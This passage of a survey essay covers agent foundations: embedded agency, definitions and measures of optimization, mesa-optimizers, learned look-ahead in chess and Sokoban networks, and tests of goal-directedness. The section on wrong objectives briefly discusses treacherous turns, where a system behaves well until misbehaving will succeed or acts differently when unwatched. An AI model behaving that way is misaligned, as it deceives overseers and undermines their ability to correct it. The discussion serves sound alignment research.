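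The negative result is also limited, because it concerns action sequences that an adversary picks. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so nobody yet knows whether it would behave well. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of another approach, which uses a *reflective oracle*. This imaginary device answers questions about programs that may also consult it, answering at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can include itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

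### Embedded equilibria

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues study several such agents together in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent has beliefs about *universes*, which describe both its own policy and its environment, and it updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts.

The difference shows when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed gains 1 by defecting, whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the copy will match it with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*, so it cooperates if *q* is above three quarters.

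In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is the best response to the others' policies, held fixed. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is the best response once the real similarities between the players are taken into account. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best response given what that player believes about the similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come arbitrarily close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium if each assigns the true universe nonzero prior probability. They also show how to satisfy this condition, using reflective oracles or a related construction of their own. Reaching an embedded equilibrium based on the real similarities requires further conditions.

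These results depend on further assumptions besides embedding. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent if its initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment. They argue that the two should not be independent, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than a universe of different ones, and Solomonoff's weights favour short descriptions. Cooperation also depends on *evidential* decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what the action indicates. An agent using *causal* decision theory considers only what the action causes, so it defects against its copy. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the evidential rule partly because it allows more cooperation. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept every step of their proof, and the theorem doesn't show that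 a physical agent has to cooperate with its copy.

To avoid dividing by zero, they require that the agent never be certain of its next action. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such uncertainty does not guarantee that the agent will compare its actions sensibly. An agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, so it would always turn left.

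### Drawing the boundary afterwards

All these agents except Orseau and Ring's have a fixed division between actions and percepts. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020) begins instead with a set of possible worlds and allows many divisions of it. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. Suppose the cup robot can put a lid on the coffee and has a sensor for wet floors:

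| Robot's option | Floor wet | Floor dry |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on | wet, lid | dry, lid |
| Lid off | wet, no lid | dry, no lid |
| Lid on only if wet | wet, lid | dry, no lid |
| Lid on only if dry | wet, no lid | dry, lid |

A fact is *controllable* if one option guarantees it and another prevents it, as with whether the lid is on. It is *observable* if, for any two options, the robot also has the option of following one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't. Whether the floor is wet is observable only because the sensor adds the last two rows. Garrabrant proves that, as long as some environment is possible, no fact can be both controllable and observable. If the lid's position were both, the robot would have the option "lid on if it is off, and off if it is on", which no world could satisfy.

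What an agent can see and do then depends on where we draw the line between agent and environment, rather than on built-in channels. If we count the cleaner who wets the floor as part of the agent, wetness becomes controllable and stops being observable, although the four worlds are the same. A frame for the time after an anvil has fallen on the robot would have a single row, because the robot no longer has any options. But every frame starts from a set of things the agent *could* do, so we can't use a frame to determine which physical objects have options, or how Emmy could work out her own.

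A *Markov blanket* looks more like a boundary that one could find by measurement. The term comes from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic models in the 1980s. A set of variables is a blanket around others if, once we know the blanket, the variables inside tell us nothing more about those outside. For the robot, this might mean

P(memory, office | camera, motors) = P(memory | camera, motors) × P(office | camera, motors).

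The neuroscientist Karl Friston divided the blanket into sensory states, like the camera's, and active states, like the motors'. He argued that anything that lasts as a distinct thing has such a blanket, and that one can describe its inner states as inferring what lies outside. On this account, the anvil destroys the robot's blanket, and so the robot, by reaching the memory without going through the camera.

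In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a feature of the model with a feature of the world. In Pearl's work, a blanket is part of a scientist's diagram and shows which variables the scientist can ignore. Friston's followers treat it as a physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. For example, our model of the robot may leave out the building's power supply, even though a drop in voltage could both dim the office lights and disturb the robot's memory. If we add the voltage to the model, the camera and motors no longer form a blanket, although the robot hasn't changed. Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as a tool for scientists, but argue that the larger claims about the boundaries of living things need philosophical assumptions that the mathematics can't supply.

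A defender can correctly answer that whether the independence holds is a fact about the world once we have fixed the physical variables and the timescale. But we have to choose them, and the choice can decide where the boundary falls. Agre had complained of the same habit among AI researchers, who mistook properties of a representation for properties of the thing it represented.

### Whether embedded agency is half a reform

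Someone who prefers a situated account might object that embedded agency makes the agent physical but keeps belief, utility and deliberation as its starting concepts. Demski and Garrabrant admit they don't understand how Emmy evaluates her options, models the world and breaks down problems, but they assume that she does. Joint AIXI and the agents in embedded equilibria still weigh hypotheses, add up rewards and compare actions.

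The charge is most convincing for the five-dollar and ten-dollar notes. A robot with the built-in rule "take the larger note" takes the ten without proving anything. The problem arises only for an agent that must derive its action from what would happen if it took each note. Demski and Garrabrant remark that people find the choice easy, and take this as a sign that human decision-making does something we don't yet understand. A situated account would suggest that people often don't make the comparison. But somebody who knew about money had to give the robot its rule. An agent facing a choice that nobody has foreseen has no such rule, so it still needs some way to consider actions it will not take.

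The charge is wrong about some of the other work. Orseau and Ring's agent need not contain beliefs, a utility function or any deliberation, although its designer has all three. Demski's proposal to assign utilities without reference to complete worlds revises one of the starting concepts. Demski and Garrabrant themselves suspect that the field is working with "the wrong basic concepts".

Researchers who keep the old concepts can reply that these concepts are idealizations, like frictionless planes in physics, and that a better theory should recover them as limits. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theorist of computation, who studies an abstract model to understand real programs and never intends to run it. The reply already holds in one respect, because the older theory is a special case of Meulemans and colleagues' theory. Their agent becomes the ordinary one when its beliefs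 about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment.

If an idealization is a limit, the error from using it should shrink as a real agent approaches the ideal conditions. The error in predictions about the outside world may well shrink, since an approximation of AIXI with more computing time can consider more programs. The error about the anvil doesn't, because the additional programs have the same form and none of them describes a blow that changes how the machine chooses. Demski and Garrabrant accept this point, writing that embedded agents must solve problems that are "different in kind" from the one AIXI approximates. The reply therefore supports keeping the ordinary concept of belief for an agent's predictions about things that don't affect its own workings, but not for its reasoning about the machine it runs on.

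## Optimization as internal search and as behaviour of a whole system

AIXI optimizes in a literal sense, since it compares every available course of action and takes the first step of the best one. AI safety writers often worry that training will produce a neural network that does something similar on a smaller scale, searching its options for the one that best serves its own objective. How likely this is depends partly on whether we define optimization as a procedure or an effect.

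### Two definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its behaviour. A planning program is an optimizer, and so is a learning algorithm, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights.

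This definition keeps most of the classical planning model, in which a system such as STRIPS has a stored criterion and compares candidates before acting. Hubinger and colleagues replace the yes-or-no goal with a score and allow the search to take place in learned weights rather than hand-written code. Under this definition, a system that reliably succeeds without comparing alternatives is still not an optimizer.

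In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) considers a whole physical system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. An *optimizing system* tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, into a smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders and their materials form such a system, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Moving billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

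This definition doesn't require an agent. A tree grows towards its full size from many starting points and can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but it can't be divided into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. Flint contrasts the tree with a robot that moves a vase, where the robot is clearly the optimizer and the vase is what it optimizes. The robot is also easier to retarget, since changing a few memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else, while changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

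### Five systems compared

| System | Internal search by an explicit objective | Tendency towards a small target set despite disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, heater and room | No | Yes, within the heater's power |
| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes, but weakly |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes | Yes, against opponents it can beat |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | No | Yes, while the sugar lasts |
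| Skilled cook in a kitchen | Sometimes | Yes |

The thermostat stores a target temperature but does not compare ways of reaching it, and the ball stores no target at all. After a push, the ball rolls back to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. Flint would treat the difference between the ball and a capable robot as one of degree, because a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier.

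The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight while the sugar around it is increasing, and otherwise tumbles more often into a random new direction. This could be called a search, which the bacterium carries out by swimming in different directions rather than by comparing them internally, so every failed attempt takes time. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth compares biologists' detailed models of *E. coli* to the inside of a neural network. These models are huge dynamical systems that are hard to interpret, even though the bacterium intuitively seems to act like an agent.

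The two definitions agree about the chess program partly because somebody plays the moves it chooses. If nobody plays them, the program has still searched, but no board has moved towards a win. Flint would then have to look for a target set in the computer's memory. Some searches have one. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess will still arrive at 1.414 if somebody overwrites the guess halfway through. But a program that goes once down a list of routes, remembering the best so far, may never recover if somebody overwrites the route it has remembered.

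A cook who has run out of eggs may well compare several other dishes. For most of the evening, though, the cook turns down the heat when the butter browns and reaches for the salt where it always is. If optimization means internal search, we would need to know what happens in the cook's head before calling this routine work optimization. Under Flint's definition, the well-arranged kitchen is part of the optimizing system, which is close to how a situated account explains the cook's skill.

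### Bottle caps and livers

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their definition with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but the only optimizer involved is the person who designed it. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), and Filan credits Abram Demski for it. Filan argues against the idea that a system optimizes for a result if the result is much better than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By that test, a bottle cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver would count as optimizing for his bank balance, because he couldn't earn any money without it.

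The test can also miss an optimizer, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a second cup robot will deliver the coffee if the first one doesn't. Removing the first robot then makes no difference to the result, although it was clearly optimizing.

Flint can rule out the bottle cap as an optimizer without looking for an algorithm inside it. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. A person earning money within an economy does form an optimizing system, but optimization is a property of that whole system, so asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

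Filan wanted a definition that one could check by reading a program's source code, which this answer doesn't provide. Part of the purpose of such a definition is to avoid running dangerous optimizers, so it is of little use if we have to watch the system run before we can apply it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that could be checked from source code.

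### Selection and control

Demski thought the first definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process can try any option, gets feedback on each and only has to get the final choice right. A *control* process follows a single path through the world, and every step counts. A cook who tests twenty versions of a sauce at home and puts the best on the menu is selecting. The same cook is controlling during dinner service, when every dish goes to a customer.

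The first definition covers only selection. A guided missile could track its target with a simple world model and steer by a fixed formula, without searching. It would then have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which seems odd. A chess program is a controller, since it has to play each game well, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski notes that using selection inside a controller is the best known way to make it very powerful, though he thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before that stage.

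Demski also connects the distinction to that between a map and its territory. The search inside a controller evaluates options in a model, but the controller's success depends on the world. If the cup robot's map has a door in the wrong place, the robot can pick the best route on the map and still drive into a wall. Demski was not sure that the distinction separates two kinds of system. It might separate two ways of analysing one system, since we can ask how well a chess program does in a real game or how well it searches its tree of moves.

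### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of optimization that ignores the optimizer's internals. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of how much of the outcome space each one takes up. The score is based on the share of that space taken up by outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The base-two logarithm of this share's reciprocal gives the score in bits. Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely states scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, while reaching the second best of eight scores log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits.

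The score depends on how an observer divides up the states. Suppose the observer sees no difference between the 512 worst of the 1,024 states and counts them as one. That leaves 513 states, and if the observer treats these as equally likely, reaching the best one scores log₂ 513, or about 9 bits. If the merged state instead keeps the combined probability of its 512 members, the score is still 10 bits. Merging states therefore doesn't change the score as long as the probabilities stay the same, but we then need a reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another.

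*How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what a random attempt would be. For the cup robot, it could mean putting the cup down at random in the office or sending random commands to the motors. Random commands would almost always leave the cup in the kitchen, so the same delivery scores many more bits by the second standard. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which might describe what we expect if the agent does nothing. A reader commented that finding the right default is more or less the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and the measure can reflect this only if the default does.

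The bits also don't measure effort or skill. In the same reader's example, one button brings about the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press.

A high score is weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a case where any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 times.

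### Utility maximization as compression

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can't capture that cold coffee is much closer to hot coffee than to a broken cup. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects bits with utilities. An efficient code uses shorter descriptions for more likely states. If a model M gives state *x* the probability P(*x* | M), the best code for M describes *x* in −log₂ P(*x* | M) bits. Wentworth defines optimizing as bringing about states that have short descriptions in some fixed code.

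Any utility function *u* on finitely many states yields such a code. Let

P(*x* | M) = 2^*u*(*x*) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^*u*(*x*) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* then takes log₂ Z − *u*(*x*) bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens it by one bit. With the cup robot's utilities of 10 for hot coffee, 6 for cold coffee and 0 for a broken cup, Z is 1,024 + 64 + 1 = 1,089. The three descriptions take about 0.09, 4.09 and 10.09 bits. The fast route, which breaks the cup one time in ten, averages 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 10.09 = 1.09 bits, while the slow route takes 4.09. The robot prefers the fast route by 3 bits, which is exactly the difference between the expected utilities of 9 and 6.

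The average description length is also the sum of the outcome's entropy, or unpredictability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from those in M. For the fast route these are 0.47 and 0.62 bits. Wentworth therefore describes a utility maximizer as trying to make the world look like a particular model. This description is exact only if the entropy is fixed. Otherwise the robot prefers certain hot coffee (0.09 bits) to matching M's probabilities perfectly (0.33 bits). Wentworth can keep the entropy fixed by including extra random events in the description of the world, whether or not they affect the coffee.

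The equivalence assumes that the agent already has a utility function, so it gives no reason to expect one in an agent whose preferences have gaps. It also needs Z to be finite. If an agent's utility is the number of cups in the world and there is no upper limit, the sum is infinite and no such M exists. The equivalence does not fix a unit for measuring optimization either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that doubling all the utilities, which changes none of the agent's choices, also doubles the bits, so the robot's 3-bit advantage could just as well be 6 bits. Finally, every behaviour fits some code, just as it fits some utility function over whole histories, so the translation, though mathematically correct, is no more useful than the utility function for identifying which systems optimize.

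### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces is itself an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective, such as the reward in training, but not the mesa-objective. Pursuing either objective may lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards.

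Their main reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that search adapts to new situations. Suppose an environment has N variants, each needing a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend. It can build a network that does *x* bits of optimization for itself in each variant, at a cost of *f*(*x*), and divide what is left among the N variants. It should then choose the *x* that maximizes

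(P − *f*(*x*)) / N + *x*.

If P is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best *x* is N/2. With ten variants (N = 10), this much internal search raises the total for each variant only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 variants, it raises the total from 100 bits to 125. Training may also produce internal search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a general program for solving mazes may be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze. However, a penalty on running time would favour ready-made rules over search.

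Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its weakest assumption is that every variant needs a different policy. Chapman's Blockhead could copy a tower of blocks without search because one routine worked for every arrangement. Having diverse variants favours search only where they don't share a structure that simpler rules can exploit.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained networks on as many as 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that does search. The networks played at grandmaster level against humans without any search program running during the game. However, they had been trained to reproduce the evaluations of an engine that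 searches, and their results alone don't show whether they had learned to search internally.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4.

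If Leela looks ahead, its activity at h4 should matter before any piece has moved. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activity at one square from the altered position into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activity at the square of the player's second move cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

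They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Switching off just one of its 4,096 connections cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe trained to read the player's next move from Leela's activity was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several, so it isn't yet evidence of search. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it was considering both. Cruz also found traces of moves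 as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probes had low accuracy on the seventh. How much the network looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

A network's look-ahead can work without deciding its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity at each layer of Leela into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output did not. The earlier tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead still worked. In 87.3% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, which later layers usually replaced with a quiet move. When they shifted the network's activity to counter the later layers' preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

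They also ruled out the explanation that training had rewarded the quiet moves. When they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Leela contains something like a search, but rules of thumb can override the result, so it fits neither side of the usual contrast between search and rules of thumb.

### Sokoban and rhyme

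In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, that learned the game by trial and error without a built-in planner. The paper reports that the network represents sequences of future actions that influence what it does, and that these plans improve with more computation. The network also learned to pace about, which gives it more time to compute.

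*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) locates part of the mechanism in channels whose activity represents a tendency to move in a given direction, now or later. Showing the network the first image ten times before it has to move raises its success rate by 4.7%, whereas a reflex would not improve with the extra time. Also in 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues altered the plans inside such a network and saw its behaviour change. They thought its method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations.

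There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Koyena Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that later words can be partly read from a model's activity at an earlier point in the text, but, as Jenner and colleagues note, they did not focus on whether the model uses that information. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a case in 2025 where a model does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", "rabbit" and "habit" were both active as possible endings before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had chosen an ending and written towards it, though this doesn't show that it scored the two words by an explicit objective. Models that reason in writing can also compare options in their text, which is a search regardless of what happens within a single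 pass through the network.

### A wrong objective without a search

The argument about inner optimizers has to apply to systems like these, in which search is partial, and to systems that may not search at all. One of its examples suggests that much of it can. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze the door is blue and something else is red, and the agent may go to the red object. An agent that simply turns towards red would do the same, so the example doesn't depend on search. Controllers as well as selectors can therefore reliably bring about something other than what training rewarded.

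The missing search matters more when the agent meets an obstacle. If a sheet of glass blocks the way to the red object, an agent that searches may find a way round that it never used in training, while one that only turns towards red pushes against the glass. Search also matters for deception. A *treacherous turn* is a plan to behave well until misbehaving will succeed. Demski thought that a powerful controller without internal selection might be severely misaligned, but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns. Such a system could still behave differently when nobody is watching if training happened to make its good behaviour depend on signs of supervision, but it would not have worked out that behaving differently was to its advantage.

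Hubinger and colleagues also reasoned that a mesa-objective, once it exists, determines what the system's behaviour appears to aim at. Leela is a small-scale counterexample, because predicting its moves from its look-ahead alone would give the wrong move in thousands of positions. Hubinger and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, and later evidence makes both doubts look reasonable.

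The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Training can produce a system that reliably brings about the wrong result, but how inventively it does so depends on how much it can work out in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can test for this by painting the doors blue and putting up glass, without first deciding whether the agent is an optimizer. Such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to make, and they require running the system, which Filan had hoped to avoid.

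## Whether goals belong to a system or to its observer

Suppose an agent has learned to head for red doors. An observer who says it wants to reach red things may be describing something in the agent, or may just have found a convenient way to predict where it will go next. Virgo and colleagues let an observer assign beliefs to a hot plate, and an observer can assign goals just as freely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this freedom does not make goals unreal, and most formal work on the question starts from his account.

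### Dennett's stances

Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and goals in the full sense.

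Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only with an enormous calculation, and the human's success would look like magic to them. They would also miss that the husband could have taken another road or gone to another shop and still arrived with the wine.

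In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett called a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. An observer therefore chooses whether to use a pattern but doesn't create it. But he accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right.

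The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the rival view that a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour. On this view, if we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal, that is only evidence that it has one. A STRIPS planner has a goal because its memory contains a formula that we can change to make the planner do something else. Pengi has no such formula and therefore no goal, although a spectator would naturally say it wants to kill bees.

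Current AI research follows both views. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, contrast behavioural measures with a mechanistic method by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a network's activity whether its training signal had been sparse or dense. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse signals produce goal-directedness, so what their classifier detects inside the network counts as a goal only if that assumption is correct.

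### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by the function it tries to maximize. If both kinds of description start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

A is the average probability, weighted by the prior, that the agent descriptions assign to the actions the system took. D is the same average for the device descriptions.

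They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, different devices, not counting occasional errors. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually took an optimal step towards it.

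The odds were hundreds of millions to one that the triangle was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the device descriptions predicted its path even less well. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, though neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

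In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured an agent if the agent descriptions allowed changes of goal, but a device if each agent had to keep one goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions and call the probability subjective. The modeller has to supply the division between inputs and outputs, the possible devices and goals, the map the agent knows, and the prior weights.

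The contrast between agents and devices also depends on the observer's computing power. Under Solomonoff's weights, which ignore running time, a device description can include a general planner together with a goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent, however long we watch it. This makes the contrast much weaker for an observer like Dennett's Martians, who never run out of computing time, although the short device description still contains the goal.

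### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the agent-and-device comparison, which considers only what a system actually does. The first is that a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to. The second is that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has such a short description that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

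Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should switch to left. It should also switch if they keep the original cheese probabilities but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong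 way.

Further experiments separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. Suppose the experimenters arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies every decision and objective in a system. One assumption is that agents choose optimally after every change, so the guarantee presupposes much of the theory of rational choice.

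The modeller must choose the variables, mark which describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and be able to change each mechanism in a way the system can learn about. These choices affect how many agents there are. In actor-critic, a common learning design, a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose what to do. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, with the actor's only objective being to choose actions the critic rates highly. A coarser model of the same program contains one agent that tries to influence the reward. When a human and a robot share one objective, which breaks one of the five assumptions, the procedure wrongly merges them into a single agent.

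By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it is no longer updated. They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. That is plausible, but it also means that the system people actually deploy may not count as having a goal under this test.

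### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the adaptation test can give different answers about essentially the same model. The test identifies an agent when the modeller draws the mouse's situation with separate variables for the mechanisms, but not when the modeller leaves those variables out. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a score that doesn't require variables to be labelled as mechanisms. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

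For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, they consider hypothetical agents that choose *d* with probability proportional to e^(β*U*(*d*, *s*)). The number β sets how strongly the agent favours options with higher expected utility *U*. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. If there are *n* options, the score is

max over β of E[log P_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

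where the average E is over what the real system does. The score is zero if the utility function predicts no better than chance.

If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting β is log 2, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 80%. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

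The modeller supplies a causal model or an environment in which to run policies, and specifies which variables might be decisions and which variables or utility functions might be the goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area beside a cliff. Widening the area from one square to three reduced the optimal policy's score from 37.8 to 16.8, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When a neural network could represent other utility functions, the best score it found stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one the designers chose predicted its behaviour better.

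| Test | What the modeller supplies | Result for an ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Inputs and outputs, possible devices and goals, prior weights | Close to a tie, since both descriptions are short |
| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, which of them are mechanisms, ways to change each one | An agent only together with its designers |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Possible decisions and goals, a model or environment | Maximum score for controlling the temperature |

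The maximum score in the last row follows from the formula if we model the room as either too cold or too hot and the heater as either on or off. The thermostat would score just as high if somebody rewired the heater so that it did the worst possible thing every time. The formula also gives the rock a maximum score if we treat its size as a decision and never vary the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues gave up the feature that ruled the rock out when they removed the mechanism variables. They acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the circumstances observed, and suggest combining it with experiments that change those circumstances.

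They also caution that, given a rich enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, which is the trivial utility representation again. They avoid this by defining goals over variables that exclude the actions, and they recommend interpreting the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that those variables provide. A low score may only mean that the variables left out what the system was pursuing.

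### Missing cheese and frames of reference

Rajcic and Søgaard test this measure with awkward cases. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is optimal for reaching the black hole. Neither case is a serious problem, because the formula gives zero whenever all policies do equally well, which is sensible when the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal.

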